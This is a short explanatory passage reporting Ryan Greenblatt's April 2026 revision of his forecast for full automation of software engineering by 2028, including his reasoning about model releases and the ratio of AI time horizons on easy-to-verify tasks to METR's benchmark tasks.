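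In April 2026 Greenblatt reversed his earlier downward update. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations. He did not see this alone as much of an update, since some models will always be larger jumps than others, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations too. The two updates together left him only slightly above his original 25%.

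He also identified a mistake in how he had translated benchmark results into abilities. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is around 20 times as long, and that a factor well above 100 is plausible. Going from 4 to 20 takes 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.
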